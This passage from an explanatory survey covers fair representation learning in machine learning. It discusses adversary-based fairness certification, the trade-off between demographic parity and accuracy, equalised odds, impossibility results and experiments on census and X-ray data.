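For the test, FRG pairs people from group 0 with people from group 1 and calculates the difference between the adversary's two guesses, each 0 or 1. The average difference over all pairs is the estimated gap. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, the average is 0.06 and δ is 10%. With Student's t-test, the upper limit is about 0.097, so the encoder passes if the user chose an ε of 0.10 and fails if the user chose 0.08.

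The width of this interval doesn't depend on the number of possible codes, because FRG estimates only one average. This is FRG's main advantage over counting. FRG also tests only one candidate encoder. If it kept trying new encoders until one passed, an unfair one would eventually pass by luck, which is also why a producer shouldn't certify 200 trees and publish the best.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions, which Luo and colleagues state. The records must be independent draws from the same population that will use the codes. The sample must be large enough for the t-test, which treats the average difference as normally distributed. The adversary must be the best possible one, though in practice they use a trained network instead.

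The last assumption is the weakest. In the example, if a better adversary could achieve a gap of 0.30, the encoder would still pass with ε = 0.10, and more test records would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap. FRG's code no longer changes while its adversary is trained, but a stronger adversary might still find a larger gap. Luo and colleagues considered limits on the gap that don't depend on an adversary, such as those from mutual information, but found them too loose to leave a useful code.

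They compared FRG with FARE and five neural methods on Adult, Heritage Health and California census data, training each 20 times with δ = 10%. FRG kept the measured gaps below ε in at least 90% of the runs, including the gaps of classifiers trained to predict S, and it found a solution at least 90% of the time. Most of the neural methods exceeded ε more often, especially when ε was small, even though their settings had met the limit on validation data. Twenty runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of at most 10%, since even 20 successes would be compatible with a rate of up to 14%.

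FARE also reliably kept the gaps below ε, but it tended to have a lower AUC than FRG, and its certificates were often several times larger than ε. Luo and colleagues criticize FARE for these loose certificates, but FARE's certificate covers every possible classifier, while FRG's limit only accounts for sampling error in the results of one trained adversary. A regulator who doesn't trust the producer's adversary can check FARE's certificate from a table of counts, but would have to test FRG's codes with its own probes.

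## What equal distributions cost in accuracy and in other kinds of fairness

Limiting the parity gap also limits accuracy when the groups have different outcome rates. A classifier that gives them the same rate of positive predictions then has to make mistakes, however informative its code is.

### The errors that parity forces

Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of the two groups with the positive outcome, and suppose a classifier gives positive predictions to the same share r of each group. In group 0, the share of positive predictions then differs from the share of positive outcomes by |p₀ − r|. Only wrong predictions can cause this difference, so the group's error rate e₀ is at least |p₀ − r|. For the same reason, e₁ is at least |p₁ − r|. Adding the two gives

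e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − r| + |p₁ − r| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove this bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Parikh and colleagues also credit a 2019 paper by McNamara, Ong and Williamson. The bound holds for every classifier with parity, even one that uses the original records. An invariant code forces parity on every classifier that uses it, so the bound applies to all of them.

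Suppose 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 would repay a loan. The lowest possible error rates depend on the share of applicants the bank approves in both groups:

| Approved in both groups | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 40% |

At least one group has an error rate of 10% or more, and all the errors may fall on one group. A bank that cares only about overall accuracy has a reason to put them on the smaller group. If group 1 makes up 5% of applicants, approving 30% of each group gives an overall error of only 1%, although one in five people in group 1 receives a loan and will default on it. If the bank approves 10% of each group instead, it turns away two-thirds of the people in group 0 who would have repaid.

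Zamani and colleagues' perfectly fair three-code example, with repayment rates of 60% and 40%, meets the bound exactly. A bank that approves codes A and B makes no mistakes in group 0 but misjudges 20% of group 1.

For a code that is only approximately invariant, Zhao and Gordon prove that

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the groups' codes. With rates of 30% and 10%, a code that limits every gap to 5 points still forces error rates that add up to at least 15%.

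### What parity cost on Adult

The bound applies to the total error, not to the error that parity adds. Zhao and Gordon's experiment shows the difference. They trained a network to predict income on the Adult dataset, where 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000. They trained it with an adversary that tried to predict sex from the last hidden layer. The error rates for men and women below follow from the sums and differences they report.

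| Weight on the adversary | Error, men | Error, women | Sum | Parity gap | Lowest sum the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 8.0% | 27.5% | 18.9 points | 0.8% |
| 1 | 19.6% | 9.0% | 28.6% | 11.3 points | 8.4% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 9.5% | 29.5% | 3.2 points | 16.5% |
| 50 | 23.6% | 12.4% | 36.0% | 2.8 points | 16.9% |

Without an adversary, the error rates already added up to 27.5%, more than the 19.7% minimum under exact parity, so the bound doesn't show that parity had to reduce accuracy here. In practice, closing most of the gap added two points to the summed error. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 added another 6.5 points and hardly changed the gap. The bound matters more when outcomes are easy to predict, because an ordinary classifier then makes few mistakes.

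Zhao and Gordon also prove that the difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of three things: the unpredictable part of the outcomes, the distance between the groups' codes, and the disagreement between the best prediction rules for the two groups. Invariance reduces the distance between the codes to zero, so the error rates must be similar if the outcomes are predictable and the same rule suits both groups. On the Adult dataset, the difference fell only from 11.5 points without an adversary to 11.2 points at the adversary's highest weight. Zhao and Gordon attribute this to noise and to differences between the best rules.

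### Equal error rates instead

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) responds to the bound by considering equal error rates across groups (equalised odds), a criterion that a perfect classifier always meets. Every classifier that uses a code satisfies this criterion if the code has class-conditional invariance, meaning that among people with the same outcome, both groups have the same distribution of codes.

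Suppose a classifier on such a code approves, in each group, 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 30% | 10% |
| Approved | 31% | 17% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 77% | 47% |

The parity gap is 14 points, which is the difference between the groups' repayment rates (0.2) times the difference between the approval rates for good and bad borrowers (0.8 − 0.1). The gap would be zero only if the groups repaid at the same rate or the classifier approved good and bad borrowers equally often.

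The same calculation works for the code itself. If it is class-conditionally invariant, then

P₀(z) − P₁(z) = (p₀ − p₁) [P(z | Y = 1) − P(z | Y = 0)].

The code is also invariant overall only if the right-hand side is zero for every z. If the outcome rates differ, the code then contains no information about Y.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove this and extend it to approximate fairness. For yes/no decisions, the difference between the approval rates of good and bad borrowers is at most

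(parity gap + larger error-rate gap) / |p₀ − p₁|.

The classifier above has a difference of 0.7, so its two gaps must add up to at least 14 points, and they add up to exactly 14. Matsui Smola and Smola tested adversarial encoders, variational encoders and LFR on three datasets and found that most of these methods fell well short of this limit. A simpler method that sets randomised cut-offs separately for each group reached the limit, but it requires S at decision time.

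They conclude that their theorem "closes the door on fair feature learning as usually posed". This overstates the result, because the theorem rules out only codes that satisfy both kinds of invariance. Most methods in this field aim only for overall invariance, and the three-code example has it while containing 0.8 bits of information about repayment.

Still, a producer has to choose. Overall invariance makes the error rates unequal between the groups. If the bank in the first table approves 20% of each group, it rejects a third of the good borrowers in group 0 and none in group 1.

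Class-conditional invariance also has drawbacks. Approval can imply a different chance of repayment in each group. In the example, approved applicants from group 0 repay 77% of the time, but those from group 1 repay only 47% of the time. The code may also have to hide useful differences between people with the same outcome. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more severe in one group. To match the groups' codes, the encoder has to give the same code to patients with different severity, so a doctor can't tell them apart from the code.

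### Codes for unknown tasks

Zemel and colleagues hoped that a single code would make any classifier later trained on it fair. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) calls this "basically a futile effort", for two reasons.

Populations change, and no useful code can guarantee parity for every population. If a classifier does not give everyone the same answer, one can always find a population in which it approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, by including only people it approves from the first group and only people it rejects from the second.

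A milder shift can also break parity. Suppose that in the producer's data, half of each group has code A and half has code B. At a new branch, 80% of group 0 applicants have code A, while group 1 is still evenly split. If the bank approves only applicants with code A, the two groups' approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. Lechner and colleagues use a different example, in which a branch has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, although the training data had 10,000 and 20,000. A change in group sizes alone would not break parity, because parity compares the approval rate within each group. The gap arises when the mix of applicants within a group changes.

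The other result is that, for two tasks in the same population, no code can allow perfect predictions on both and also force every classifier to have equal error rates across groups on both, unless the groups have equal outcome rates on both tasks. Suppose the tasks are to predict who will repay and who will move house. In group 0, 30% will repay, and in group 1, 10% will. In each group, half of those who repay and half of those who don't will move. A code that allows perfect predictions on both tasks must reveal who will repay. A user could then predict that exactly those people will move, and would be wrong about 30% of the non-movers in group 0 and 10% in group 1.

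Nobody who wanted accurate predictions would use such a rule, so the theorem matters mainly for malicious users. A user who wants only accuracy and can predict both outcomes perfectly has equal error rates of zero on both tasks.

Lechner and colleagues also prove that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair but allow the greatest possible unfairness when combined. A bank that buys codes from two bureaus might exploit this even if each bureau has tested its own codes.

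Parity is achievable when the producer knows the population and it stays the same. *Fair Representation* (2021) addresses the case where the task is unknown. When outcome rates are equal across groups, its codes satisfy seven group fairness criteria exactly. When the rates differ, they do so only approximately, and the producer has to trade fairness against how well the codes separate the outcomes.

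Class-conditional invariance still holds under a common kind of change, in which the outcome rate in a group changes but people with a given outcome look the same as before. The codes still match across groups within each outcome. Parikh and colleagues trained encoders on data with equal outcome rates and tested them on data in which one group had far fewer positive cases. With overall invariance, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional invariance, the error-rate gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, but the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

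### Tests on tables and X-rays

In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They mainly used fair normalizing flows, which encode each group with its own invertible map, because this method came closest to removing S from the tabular data. To widen the difference in outcome rates, they removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. On Adult, this left 6% of women and 31% of men with high incomes.

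| Dataset | Constraint | AUC | Parity gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | none | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| | full invariance | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| | class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | none | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| | full invariance | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| | class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS | none | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| | full invariance | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
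| | class-conditional | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | none | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| | full invariance | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| | class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Full invariance nearly closed the parity gap on every dataset, but it widened the error-rate gap on all the tabular datasets except COMPAS, four of the five. On Adult, the average predicted probability of a high income was about 12 percentage points too high for women and 11 too low for men, because the code could no longer reflect the difference between the groups.

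The altered outcome rates do not fully explain these results. Full invariance still left an error-rate gap of 0.27 on the Dutch census data with its original outcome rates (33% for women and 63% for men).

However, the table probably makes full invariance look more harmful than it is. The tabular results come from the strongest setting, where the loss that Balunović and colleagues designed for these flows gives no weight to predicting Y. Class-conditional flows use Y even at that setting, because they match people within each outcome. Parikh and colleagues report a better balance between parity and performance at weaker settings. On the Dutch data, the error-rate gap at weak settings was about the same as without any constraint.

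The error-rate gap also depends on the classifier's cut-off, which Parikh and colleagues chose on validation data to separate the two outcomes as well as possible. With a cut-off of 0.5 instead, full invariance on Adult had a gap of only 0.06, the same as class-conditional invariance, because the classifier made few positive predictions for anyone.

The evidence for class-conditional invariance on Adult is weaker than the table suggests. The table gives an error-rate gap of 0.08, but a run-by-run listing in the appendix gives gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 for the same altered data. The listing's gaps for COMPAS and the Dutch data are also larger than the table's, but by less. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The table and the listing match for full invariance.

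On the X-rays, flows reduced the parity gap between men and women to about 0.01 and lowered the diagnostic AUC by only about 0.01. Training for full invariance also narrowed the error-rate gap for fluid in the lungs and for an enlarged heart. This is consistent with the theory because the invariance was far from complete. Probes still predicted sex with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98.

The conflict did appear as the constraint became stronger. For fluid in the lungs, a medium setting gave a parity gap of 0.07 and an error-rate gap of 0.02. The strongest setting lowered the parity gap to 0.01 but raised the error-rate gap to 0.05. The results for an enlarged heart followed the same pattern.

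In the leakage tests, sex was still easy to recover from the X-ray codes after adversarial training. The MMD penalty hid sex but lowered diagnostic accuracy somewhat. Conditioning the adversary on the diagnosis did not help. Parikh and colleagues suspect that some of the benefits reported for invariance in earlier work came from methods that had failed to remove S.

### Can removal be both effective and harmless?

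In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) reach a more general conclusion about accuracy. They divide a record into features that the outcome causes, such as the lesion in a photograph of a skin lesion, and features that the sensitive attribute causes, such as the colour of the surrounding skin.

They call removal effective if it takes out information about S that an ordinary network would have encoded. They call it harmless if the code keeps everything in the record that helps to predict Y on the test data. The argument then runs as follows:

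1. An ideally trained network encodes skin colour only if it helps to predict the diagnosis once the lesion is known.
2. Removal is therefore effective only if skin colour helps in the training data.
3. Removal is harmless only if skin colour doesn't help in the test data.
4. If the training and test data have the same distribution, both cannot be true.

Most experiments split one dataset at random into training and test data, so they meet the condition in the last step. We should therefore not expect removing S to improve accuracy on such a test.

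The first step is an idealisation, because real networks learn from limited data and may encode features they don't need. In the X-ray experiments of Parikh and colleagues, flows removed much of the information about sex but barely changed the diagnostic AUC, so most of what they removed was apparently of little use for diagnosis. Removing such information can thus be nearly harmless in practice, even if it cannot improve on an ideal network.

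Jones and colleagues tested their argument in 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. When the training and test data were alike, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or reduced it for both groups. They then altered one group's training data by corrupting images, dropping cases to change how common the disease was, or changing labels, and tested on clean data. Removal clearly benefited the affected group only when the images were corrupted and the group was easy to recognise from them.

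How easily a network can recognise a group varies widely. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, found that networks could predict sex with an AUC of 0.64 from retinal photographs and up to 0.99 from chest X-rays. Where groups were hard to recognise, removing information about S lowered accuracy for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that the features related to S and to the disease are more entangled in these cases, so removing one damages the other.

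### The case for parity

All these costs are measured against recorded outcomes, which may themselves be unfair. Suppose 30% of both groups have a disease, but doctors miss two-thirds of the cases in group 1, so the records show a rate of 10% in group 1 and 30% in the other group. A classifier that is right about everyone gives both groups 30% positive predictions. Judged by the records, it is wrong about 20% of group 1, which is exactly the error that the bound requires. A classifier that misses the same cases as the doctors has no errors according to the records and satisfies equalised odds perfectly. Jones and colleagues accept that test data can share the bias of the training data, and that maximising accuracy on such data then favours models that reproduce the bias.

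Some evidence suggests that hiding S could help when labels are wrong. Jones and Glocker relabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative, then trained ordinary networks on the data. Accuracy fell significantly only where the group was easy to recognise. Where the group was harder to recognise, the networks apparently had to treat both groups alike and learned from the other group's correct labels. But adversarial removal of S brought little benefit when Jones and colleagues changed labels. Incomplete removal may be part of the reason, since adversarial training often leaves S recoverable.

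Records alone cannot show whether doctors missed cases in group 1 or whether the disease is rarer there. If it is rarer, parity produces false alarms or missed cases. Someone who knows the field has to judge which differences between groups are unfair before anyone can choose a method. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem.

A company or a legislature may also want parity for its own sake, even if the recorded outcomes are correct, for example to open a profession to a group it has long excluded. The bound then shows how much accuracy the policy gives up, but it is not an argument against the policy. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring and equal error rates in criminal justice. Lechner and colleagues argue against parity with the example of criminal convictions. They say that a court that convicts all the guilty and nobody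 else is not unfair, even if the conviction rates of two groups differ.

Parity can also conflict with treating similar people alike, as when the variational fair autoencoder gives different codes to applicants who have the same savings but belong to different groups. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict but adds that similar treatment is not enough for fairness. If past discrimination lowered one group's savings, a rule that treats equal savings equally preserves that disadvantage.

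A third reason for overall invariance is that the producer of a representation may not trust its user, as McNamara and colleagues describe. Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer overall invariance to class-conditional invariance, but in their comparison they assume that someone trains a classifier for a known target. A bureau that fears deliberate discrimination needs to limit how much any classifier can discriminate, and only overall invariance brings that limit to zero.

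Class-conditional invariance offers partial protection because, by the formula above, no classifier on such a code can have a parity gap larger than |p₀ − p₁|. If the two groups repay at rates of 30% and 10%, even a hostile bank could not create a gap of more than 20 points, and an honest bank could still predict repayment perfectly. But to train this code, the bureau needs to know who repaid, and the bank may keep those records private.
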